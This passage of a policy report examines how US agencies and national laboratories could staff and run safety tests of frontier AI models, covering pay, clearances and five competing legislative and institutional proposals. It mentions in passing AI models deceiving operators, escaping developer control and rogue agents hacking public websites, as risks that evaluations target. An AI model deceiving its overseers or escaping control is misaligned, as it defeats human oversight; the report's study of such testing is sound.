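Congress could also copy a rule from the nuclear weapons program. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the state of the stockpile, and the law requires the secretaries of energy and defense to send these assessments unaltered to the president, who must then send them to Congress. If the same rule applied to model tests, DOE could add its own comments but couldn't rewrite a director's warning.

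The public would still need an unclassified notice. Before each test, the laboratory, sponsor and developer could agree to publish the model's exact version, the test dates, the hours spent on elicitation and whether the testers had a copy without safeguards. They could also agree on whether to disclose that the model had crossed a danger threshold. The notice should list the laboratory's contracts with the developer and any free services it receives. If the laboratory announced the start of every test, outsiders could tell when a promised notice was missing, and Congress could ask why.

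## Can they hire and keep enough evaluators?

Having two teams test the same model makes the result more trustworthy but takes twice as many people. Machine-learning specialists who can bring out a model's full ability are the hardest to find, because AI companies want them too and pay far more. Laboratories and research centers can compete for them better than a government agency can, since their staff aren't federal employees. But government control of their costs, citizenship rules, and slow clearances take away much of that advantage.

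### What can a contractor offer?

A federal agency usually has to pay new employees on a fixed scale and follow civil service rules for advertising jobs and ranking applicants. The contractor that runs a laboratory can choose employees and negotiate salaries much as a company would.

A weapons laboratory can't change its pay scales freely. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) must review any change to its contractors' pay or benefits that raises a contract's total cost, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). A laboratory that wanted a special pay scale for AI evaluators would probably need this approval. GAO found that officials aimed to decide within 60 days but didn't formally track how long they took. Contractors said that waiting for permission to add benefits such as paid paternity leave could put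 them at a disadvantage.

NNSA promised to act on GAO's advice by the end of 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA plans to tweak HR processes after GAO recommendations about recruiting, retention* (2024). A laboratory could tolerate one 60-day wait to set up a new pay scale, but it would struggle if it had to wait again every time AI companies raised their offers.

Critics of DOE think it interferes in much more than pay. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that a growing chain of officials approved and rechecked decisions that laboratory managers should make. DOE has some reason to be careful. In 2004, Los Alamos shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student.

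Citizenship is a stricter limit than pay. Foreign nationals can't apply for a DOE clearance, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. A Canadian with ten years of experience testing models could therefore work only on a laboratory's unclassified tests. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so this excludes a large part of the field from classified testing.

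### How big is the pay gap?

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, had a cap of $195,200 in 2025. The table applies the Federation's multiples to that figure.

| Employer | What limits pay | Rough level |
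|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's testing center | Federal pay rules | Up to about $195,000 for most staff |
| NNSA laboratory | The contractor's own scale, NNSA's cost reviews and the budget | Can exceed the federal cap, but contractors report trouble offering competitive salaries |
| Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC | The operator's own scale and the budget | The whole budget comes to about $186,000 per employee |
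| Frontier developer, new PhD | The market | Often about $390,000 |
| Frontier developer, senior researcher | The market | About $976,000 or more |

The industry figures are for total compensation, which usually includes company shares, while the federal cap covers salary. Shares can lose value and a federal job comes with a pension, but these differences are unlikely to close a gap of this size for a senior researcher.

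The Federation reports that the Software Engineering Institute has an annual budget of about $130 million and a staff of roughly 700, which works out to about $186,000 per employee. That has to cover buildings, computers and travel as well as salaries, so the average salary must be well below $186,000. The institute could pay a few specialists much more, but it couldn't pay everyone what an AI company would without a far larger budget.

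Paying forty people what a new PhD earns in industry would cost $15.6 million a year, more than the whole budget of the Commerce Department's testing center. Matching that pay for only the six specialists a team needed most would add about $1.2 million a year over paying them at the federal cap. Finding that money might be easier than explaining to a physicist with 20 years' experience why a colleague just out of graduate school earns twice as much.

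A senior recruit may also own shares in a former employer. The Federation mentions this as a complication for government jobs, and it would matter at a laboratory too. Someone with $2 million of OpenAI stock shouldn't grade an OpenAI model, but the stock might be hard to sell while the company is private. The recruit could test only other companies' models, though a small team may need that person to test OpenAI's too.

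### How long does a clearance take?

A new Q clearance takes about half a year. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) include DOE's 2025 figures for its contractors' employees. Excluding the slowest tenth of cases, new Q clearances averaged 153 days in one month and 187 in another. In early 2022, the average was 105 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022).

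The table compares DOE with other parts of the government. Its fiscal year 2024 figures for DOE come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for workers with security clearances. The figure for L clearances in early 2025 comes from the site's *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

| Applicants | Top Secret or Q, days | Secret or L, days | Cases in the average |
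|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, fiscal year 2024 | 144–174 | 82–98 | Fastest 90% |
| DOE, 2025 | 153 and 187 in two of the months | 96 in January–March | Fastest 90% |
| All agencies, October–December 2025 | 205 | 92 | Fastest 90% |
| Defense contractors, October–December 2025 | 227 | 156 | Fastest 90% |
| Defense contractors, around mid-2026 | 243 | 197 | All |

The figures for all agencies come from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, and the late-2025 figures for defense contractors come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The newest defense figures include the slowest cases, so they don't prove that the wait has grown since 2025.

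ClearanceJobs reports that of the 243 days a Top Secret clearance took, 20 went to paperwork, 97 to the investigation and 126 to the decision. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

All of these numbers are rough. GAO (2025) reviewed clearance data that agencies had sent to the Director of National Intelligence and found that more than 60% of it was unreliable.

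A new testing team would add little to DOE's clearance queue. Officials made about 9,300 initial Q clearance decisions for DOE contractors in 2025, so 20 more applicants would add roughly 0.2%. Most would probably succeed, since a defense official told the advisory committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. DOE applicants also have to pass a drug test, which people who use cannabis legally under state law, as in California, may not expect.

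A laboratory can avoid most of the wait by hiring people who already have clearances. The Department of Energy doesn't require a new background review for someone with a current clearance from another federal agency, according to its *Defense Nuclear Security*. Within the Defense Department, accepting an already vetted person takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But cleared machine-learning specialists are scarce, and most of them already do other national security work.

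### What can recruits do while they wait?

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary determination based on fingerprints and quick record checks. For high-risk jobs, the preliminary determination took an average of 23 days in early 2026, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog. These figures are government-wide and based on incomplete reporting, so a particular laboratory could be slower.

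Evaluators who start work before getting a clearance can't access Restricted Data, but much of the testing doesn't require classified information. They could spend six months without a clearance building software for running agents, writing unclassified biology questions, trying to get past a model's safeguards, or checking whether it takes forbidden shortcuts.

Hiring programmers without clearances makes classified tests harder to run. If an agent fails a secret task because a new recruit's software mishandles a prompt, a cleared colleague can't show the recruit that prompt and may have to invent a harmless one that causes the same fault. The team should therefore have at least one cleared programmer from the start, even if hiring one is expensive.

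Getting a new secure room accredited could take longer than getting staff cleared. Industry representatives told the advisory committee in March 2026 that accrediting such facilities took 12 to 18 months. The laboratories already have secure rooms, so they would have a large head start over a new center, as long as another program gave up one of its rooms.

### The ceiling on Defense Department centers

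Congress limits how much work the Defense Department can buy from its own FFRDCs. Each year's defense funding law sets a maximum number of "staff years of technical effort", which the department divides among its centers. Gallo cites section 8026 of Public Law 119-75 as the latest version. In the early 2020s the limit was about 6,000 staff years across all the centers.

A 40-person team would use less than 1% of a ceiling that size. But the department already wants more work than the ceiling allows. Defense officials told GAO in 2018 that the ceiling significantly constrained their use of the centers and that they had to postpone some work to later years. If Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute started testing models for the department, some radar or software project would probably have to wait.

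The ceiling is meant to make the department choose its most important work and stop the centers from drifting into jobs that companies could do. It may not do this well. The Defense Business Board, a group of executives who advise the department, said it wasn't clear how rigorously officials divided the staff-years.

Work for other agencies doesn't count toward the ceiling, so Commerce could pay the Software Engineering Institute for 40 evaluators without using any of the Defense Department's allowance, if Defense agreed. If Defense paid for the same 40 people, they would normally count. Recent versions of the law have also exempted work that intelligence programs pay for, which could let the National Security Agency use more evaluators for its cyber tests.

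The limit doesn't apply to the DOE laboratories or to MITRE's cybersecurity center for Commerce. Raising it wouldn't by itself create jobs, because the department would still need money for the extra work.

### Are the laboratories losing people?

The best public figures, from GAO, are reassuring but cover only fiscal years 2018 to 2022. NNSA's contractors generally met their staffing plans in that period. The share of employees who left each year was similar to the federal government's and much lower than industry's, though it jumped in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans quit their jobs.

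Fiscal year 2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures don't reflect the hiring race that followed. They also cover a workforce of about 55,000, in which AI specialists are a tiny group. If a laboratory with 10,000 employees lost half of its 20 best machine-learning evaluators, its overall attrition would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. A sponsor would have to count those specialists separately, and find out where the ones who left went, to know whether it could keep a testing team.

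NNSA has been slow to plan. A major review in 2022 recommended a plan to revitalize its science facilities and workforce, according to GAO. In 2026 GAO was still urging the agency to complete a comprehensive analysis of the investment its workforce needed, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes government documents.

The shortage may be worse among the officials who oversee the laboratories. NNSA has about 1,800 federal employees supervising the 55,000 contractor staff, and its administrator told Congress in 2023 that it faced a limited pool of applicants and high attrition, according to GAO. FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports that the agency's nonproliferation office has had trouble keeping scientists because of the workload. A laboratory could hire excellent evaluators and still wait weeks for an overworked official to approve a test or decide who may see the results.

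Research centers can also lose people when a sponsor cuts spending. In April 2025, MITRE was preparing to lay off 442 people in Virginia that June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Leidos, MITRE making layoffs in Virginia* (2025). It isn't clear how many of them worked in its FFRDCs or on AI. Other institutions could have hired those with clearances fairly quickly, but a team that breaks up loses its shared tools and habits even if every member finds another job.

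The temporary funding law of late 2026 probably made hiring harder at DOE's laboratories too. An evaluator with an offer from Anthropic is unlikely to wait for Congress to decide whether a laboratory can create a new position.

### A 40-person team

Suppose NNSA asks one of its laboratories to build a team of 40, with 20 transfers who already have Q clearances and 20 new hires who don't. Managers release ten of the transfers at once and the other ten after four months, when they have handed over their work. The first five new hires start after three months, and five more start every two months until all 20 are there. These assumed hiring times are fairly optimistic for specialists whom AI companies also want.

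Each of the twenty new hires applies for a Q clearance on their first day. Eighteen get it after 187 days, the longer of the two averages from DOE's 2025 figures. The other two, one among the first ten hires and one among the last ten, wait a year.

| Months after approval | Transfers | New hires at work | New hires with a Q clearance | Whole team | Available for classified tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
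| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 40 | 29 |
| 18 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 40 | 39 |

The team reaches full size after nine months, but nearly everyone can do classified work only after about 15 months. Stein and colleagues estimated that up to a dozen specialists might work on a single threat. If so, the laboratory would have almost enough people to cover nuclear weapons after three months, but would need a year to staff two classified subjects comfortably.

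The mix of skills matters as much as the number of people. If all the transfers were weapons scientists, nobody on the team would have both a clearance and experience with AI agents until the first new hires were cleared, about nine months in. A sensible group might include six machine-learning specialists, six weapons designers and programmers, four nonproliferation analysts and four chemists or biologists.

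The six machine-learning specialists would probably come from the Genesis Mission, whose scientists would badly miss them. The designers and programmers would come from nuclear stockpile programs, the four analysts from work on foreign weapons programs, and the chemists and biologists perhaps from work on detecting dangerous substances. NNSA could pay those programs to hire replacements, but they would need clearances too, so existing work would suffer for most of a year.

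The table also doesn't account for people leaving. Replacing a cleared evaluator with an uncleared recruit takes about nine months: three to hire the person and six to get the clearance. If 10% of the team left each year, four posts would each lack a cleared person for nine months, so an average of three would lack one at any time. If AI companies hired away 25% a year, the average would be seven or eight, almost a fifth of the team. The laboratory might do better to recruit 45 people than to fight over the salary of every person who threatens to leave.

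Hiring people who already have security clearances would speed up the first year, but it would take them from other security programs. Keeping a list of interested specialists with current clearances would help more, especially if their employers agreed in advance to lend them for a few weeks.

### Would researchers accept less money?

The Federation of American Scientists thinks an FFRDC could attract people who would never join the civil service. It argues that companies keep many senior researchers on secret commercial projects, with little chance to do fundamental work and publish it. Many top researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower pay.

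But universities compete with the laboratories for researchers. A professor can choose a research question, hire foreign students and publish without asking a sponsor. Someone who leaves OpenAI for freedom may not want a job that requires a Q clearance and a review of every paper. The Federation's evidence shows that some researchers will accept lower pay for more freedom, but not that they would choose a government testing team.

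Its proposed center would do a lot of open research, which a nuclear testing team can't. An evaluator who discovers that a model can solve a secret weapons problem may never be able to describe the finding to a future employer. Even unclassified results may have to stay secret until the developer releases the model. This secrecy could matter more than a lower salary to a young researcher who needs publications to get the next job.

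The laboratories can offer things that universities can't, such as access to models without safeguards and colleagues who have designed nuclear weapons. Many talented physicists have spent their careers on work they couldn't discuss because they thought it was important or found the problems interesting. Some AI researchers would probably feel the same way about finding a model's dangerous abilities before its release.

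A laboratory could appeal to more evaluators by splitting the job between testing and research. An evaluator might spend three days a week on tests and two on research that the laboratory promises to let them publish, such as better ways to elicit a model's abilities. Los Alamos published its biology experiment with ChatGPT, and Argonne published its evaluation methods, so national laboratories can publish this kind of research. The laboratory would have to protect the research days even in busy periods, because developers release models so often that managers could always find a reason to cancel them.

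Short appointments might also attract people who don't want to give up industry pay permanently. A two-year term works well for unclassified tests, but someone who waits 187 days for a Q clearance would be unable to do classified work for about a quarter of the term. An evaluator who plans to return to Anthropic also has a reason to judge its models leniently. For nuclear tests, it may be easier to teach machine learning to weapons scientists who have already accepted the secrecy than to persuade machine-learning specialists to accept it.

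## Which arrangements have been proposed, and how do they compare?

By the end of 2026 there were five main proposals for who should test frontier models on the government's behalf: a compulsory program in DOE, a new research center for Commerce, a checking role for the Defense Department's existing centers, a bigger version of Commerce's present testing center, and private auditors. Only the proposal for a new center includes a staffing estimate, so it's hard to tell how badly hiring problems would affect the others. The proposals also differ in whether developers have to take part and what happens if testers find something dangerous.

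### A compulsory program in DOE

On September 29, 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part.

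The trillion-parameter model in the earlier computing example takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, so the bill would cover it. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill would not apply, although the model might be almost as capable. The secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

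The bill's main strength is that developers would have to give DOE a model's code, training data and weights on request, along with details of how they trained it. No voluntary arrangement can guarantee this access. The bill also treats publishing open weights as a release, so DOE could get those models while there was still time to act.

Under the bill, DOE would offer "standardized and classified" tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and, where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines very broadly. The definition includes deceiving operators and escaping human control, which no agency now has a clear duty to test for. It also includes significant harm to labor markets, and it's hard to see how a red team would test for that.

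The bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, for refusing to take part or for releasing a model without doing so. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin many start-ups but is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion.

But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests. It bans release only by developers that haven't taken part or haven't supplied what DOE asked for, so a company could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. DOE might argue that a company hasn't taken part until testing is finished. Because the bill sets no deadline for testers, that reading would let slow testing hold up a release indefinitely. A court would probably have to settle the question.

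The sponsors mainly want the tests to inform future laws. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing, and update the plan every year. If superintelligence seemed likely, DOE would also have to propose ways to control it, including possible nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

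Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice and would certainly grow into more. The first claim seems right, but the requirement as written is fairly light regulation for a company willing to share its model.

The bill provides no new funding, sets no staffing level, and doesn't mention the national laboratories. DOE couldn't hire and clear a new team in 90 days, so it would have to borrow people from the laboratories. In the earlier example of a 40-person team, only ten people could do classified tests after three months.

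The older *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), from Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, would have created at least eight AI centers at national laboratories and required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers. As introduced, it authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, though most of the authorized work was building and using AI. It also included a program to evaluate risks, such as models helping to produce nuclear weapons information or deceiving their operators, but that program gave DOE no power to demand a company's model. A Senate committee approved an amended version in November 2024, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

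### Could the DOE bill pass?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has co-sponsored it, and a broader draft bill from her office has a section on the same evaluation program. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the November election. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

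President Trump is the biggest obstacle to any compulsory scheme. In May he postponed his own cyber order because he feared it would hinder America's lead over China. His administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Hawley supported the order but told reporters, "I would go farther."

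*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to reach the 67 needed to override a veto.

The American AI Security Act, a newer alternative to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would put NSA in charge of testing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Commerce would write the regulations, and developers would have to give NSA access before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one. NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model has serious cyber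 abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Under this bill, a developer whose model got a bad result would generally have to carry out NSA's recommendations before release. To protect companies from endless reviews, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Staffing is therefore critical, since an overworked NSA could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. NSA would also need to borrow biologists.

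### A new laboratory for Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a Commerce FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory and describes two versions. The small one would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center MITRE runs for Commerce. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

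The full version might cost more than $130 million, because the institute spent $157 million on research alone in fiscal year 2025. Even $130 million is 13 times CAISI's annual budget.

The small version is supposed to prove its worth quickly, and the Federation accepts that the small version couldn't cover everything Commerce needs. If it had 30 researchers and each threat needed 12, it could cover two threats properly. That might be enough for cyber and biology, but it would leave six people for standards, export controls and everything else.

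Commerce would set the laboratory's priorities, and CAISI would judge its work. The Federation wants CAISI and the laboratory to exchange information and staff, which should help CAISI's officials keep up technically, but they would still be supervising a center many times the size of their own.

The laboratory would have no authority over a model's release, and developers would take part voluntarily. Its mission would include supporting exports of American AI, which is awkward for a tester because a frightening report about an American model could help foreign competitors.

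The laboratory would do long-term research as well as tests. It could work out why a model behaves as it does, or how to predict its performance on real tasks from a short evaluation. Testers badly need better methods because benchmarks become outdated quickly, but a team that is always testing the next release has little time to develop them.

The Federation wants the laboratory running within two years, and recent FFRDCs took about 18 months from the first announcement. If Commerce announced its plan in January 2027, the laboratory could open around July 2028. Homeland Security took about as long to replace its first research center. It published a notice in April 2008 and chose MITRE as the operator in 2009. Homeland Security had a law authorizing such centers, though, and Commerce would also need Congress to keep funding the laboratory.

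### Should someone check NSA's standard?

The Federation of American Scientists made a second, much cheaper proposal in October 2026. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that under the cyber order the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no technical expert outside the process could catch a mistake.

Suppose the benchmark gives an agent ten minutes for a task that real attackers would let it work on for ten hours. A dangerous model fails the benchmark, so NSA concludes that the model isn't covered. The agency has applied its own standard correctly, but the standard is wrong, and the people who wrote it are the least likely to notice the error.

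Liu overstates NSA's control a little, since the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark. But NSA almost certainly has the most expertise of the three in offensive hacking, so the others may defer to it.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its existing FFRDCs as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This division of roles follows FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and officials decide whether to authorize it. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models, so that a power company, for example, could tell whether it qualifies.

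The four centers she names don't depend on AI developers for money, but the concern here is independence from NSA. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes NSA. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for NSA itself, so it would be a strange choice to check NSA's judgment. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be better. A DOE laboratory would be more independent still, though it would need DOE's permission.

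Liu acknowledges the obvious objection, delay, but replies that the extra time and cost are manageable because the centers already have Defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is a good answer on setup costs, but it doesn't show that the staff are available, and Congress limits how much work the department can buy from the centers.

The delay depends on what the assessors check. Reviewing the benchmark twice a year needn't hold up any model. If the assessors had to confirm every result and took ten days to do it, NSA would have only 20 days of its 30-day window for testing. Reviewing the benchmark in advance and rechecking a few results afterwards would avoid most of the delay, though the recheck might find a mistake only after the model was released.

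Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed the same lack of outside evaluators when Trump signed the order. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman proposes rules that would let qualified third parties test the models, because government staff alone may not keep up with the number of releases. Joe O'Brien wants a reserve of experts with clearances who can join in an emergency. This would avoid the long wait for clearances, but the experts would still need an approved machine and up-to-date tests when they arrived.

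### A larger Commerce testing center

Giving Commerce's existing testing center more money would change the least. The center already has access agreements with major developers and can invite laboratory scientists to join its tests through the TRAINS taskforce. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted to advance Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Appropriators would still have to provide the money.

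There's no agreed price for a bigger center. Forty evaluators paid at the 2025 federal cap would cost about $7.8 million in salaries, leaving little of a $10 million budget for computers or other staff. Matching the British center would take about $70 million more a year. Borrowed scientists cost the center almost nothing because their own departments pay them, which also gives those departments a good reason to call them back.

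Other bills could give the center's findings legal force. The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could also stop a company from using such a model internally. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models. The Commerce testing center would be the natural place for either job, but its new closeness to the White House would then matter much more.

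The FRONTIER Act may still change. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was revising it in November and might advance it without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

### Private auditors

Private auditing could start first. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to have an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The government doesn't pay for this, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one or stop the audits. Blumenthal said at a September 30 hearing that companies could decide they were no longer "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

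Several proposals would require outside checks by law. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Nondisclosure agreements could then no longer keep such a result from the government, which is one of the worst problems with private testing.

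But the draft makes it hard to act on the warning. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably and soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. That would suit Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk earlier in the year, but it would also make it clearer which agency to call.

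On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Three House members from both parties had released their own outline on November 19. One of them, Representative Celeste Maloy, said it would have outsiders check companies' work. It also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

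Some states already have laws on outside evaluation, and Congress could weaken them. Anthropic's draft would override some of these laws. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, while Trahan's newer outline would keep state laws that offer stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

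Gottheimer objects that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. He is right about classified tests, but most tests of hacking and biology don't need secret information, so private testers can be useful without replacing the government. Time may be a bigger problem. According to Rosen and O'Brien, outside evaluators working with frontier companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because they had so little time.

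### One model, 30 days before release

Suppose a developer offers testers a new model 30 days before its planned release. In the company's own trials, the model combined several software flaws to take over a practice network, and it told a virologist exactly why an experiment had failed. Suppose also that the model is large enough to be covered by every proposed arrangement, and that each arrangement is already running as its supporters intend.

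Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, DOE can demand the weights on day one. If DOE has kept a team and an approved computer ready, its biologists and hackers can start testing the same day. Otherwise it spends the first week asking laboratories for staff. DOE officials and any cleared outside assessors can see the classified results. The developer gets a formal report, but employees without clearances can't read the classified parts. The bill doesn't require a public version, and the developer can probably release the model on day 30 whatever the report concludes.

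The National AI Laboratory can start testing on day one only if the developer agrees, probably through Commerce's existing testing center. The full version of the laboratory can test for hacking and biological risks at the same time, but the small version may have to test only the one that looks worse. The laboratory's cleared staff can see classified results if they need them for their work. The laboratory can publish unclassified findings after the model's release if neither Commerce nor the developer objects.

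If Defense centers check the standards, NSA runs its classified benchmark on day one, ideally one the centers approved months earlier. The centers and a few officials see the results, and almost nothing becomes public. The order's threshold covers only hacking, so NSA could find the model's cyber ability unremarkable and have no formal way to act on the virologist's warning about biology. The developer would have to ask Commerce's testing center for a separate biology test. There may be time for one, because the public release can come well after the order's 30 days end.

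An enlarged Commerce testing center can start on both subjects under its existing agreements. Its own staff can run the unclassified tests, but it needs NSA or DOE for the classified parts. If those experts arrive on day eight, they have 22 days left. Only cleared members of the group see the classified results, so the center may have to give the developer a vague warning. The center could publish an unclassified summary if its agreement with the developer allowed one, but it has recently stopped publishing assessments.

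A private auditor may find it easiest to start, because it already has a contract and its staff, if embedded in the company, may have used the model for weeks. They can test both dangers with unclassified material, but they can't see the government's secret results without clearances and a need to know. Their contract determines what they can publish. Under Anthropic's draft bill, if they found an imminent danger on day 10, Commerce would know by day 13 and have 17 days to convince a judge.

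None of the five could finish a proper biology experiment with human volunteers in a month. They would all have to rely on automated questions and a few days of expert red-teaming, which are more likely to raise a suspicion than to confirm or rule it out. Gottheimer's bill would help a little by allowing 60 days. It would also require the developer to address NSA's recommendations before release, if NSA finished in time.

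| | DOE program | National AI Laboratory | Defense centers checking NSA's standard | Larger Commerce testing center | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | DOE, with outside assessors where feasible | The new center | NSA tests models, and the centers check the standard | The Commerce testing center, with experts on loan | Firms working for the developer |
| Who decides on release | The developer, once it has cooperated | The developer | The developer; NSA decides only whether a model is "covered" | The developer, unless Congress gives Commerce emergency powers | The developer, though a judge could stop it under Anthropic's draft |
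| Compulsory for developers? | Yes | No | No | No | Not under the accord, but yes under Anthropic's draft |
| Yearly cost | No figure and no new funding | Tens of millions of dollars (small) or about $130 million (full) | No estimate; Defense would probably pay | $10 million now; no agreed figure for growth | No estimate; developers pay under the accord |
| Possible start | 90 days after the bill becomes law | About 18 months after an announcement | When Defense assigns the work | Now, but growth needs money | End of 2026 under the accord |
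| Ready on day one of the case | Both subjects, if DOE has kept a team ready | Both in the full version, perhaps one in the small | Cyber only | Unclassified tests of both | Unclassified tests of both |
| Who sees classified results | DOE and cleared assessors | Cleared staff and officials | NSA, the centers and a few officials | Cleared staff and partner agencies | Usually not the auditors |
| Who can publish | DOE, but it has no duty to | The center, if Commerce and the developer agree | Almost nobody | The testing center, if its agreements allow | The auditor, if its contract allows |
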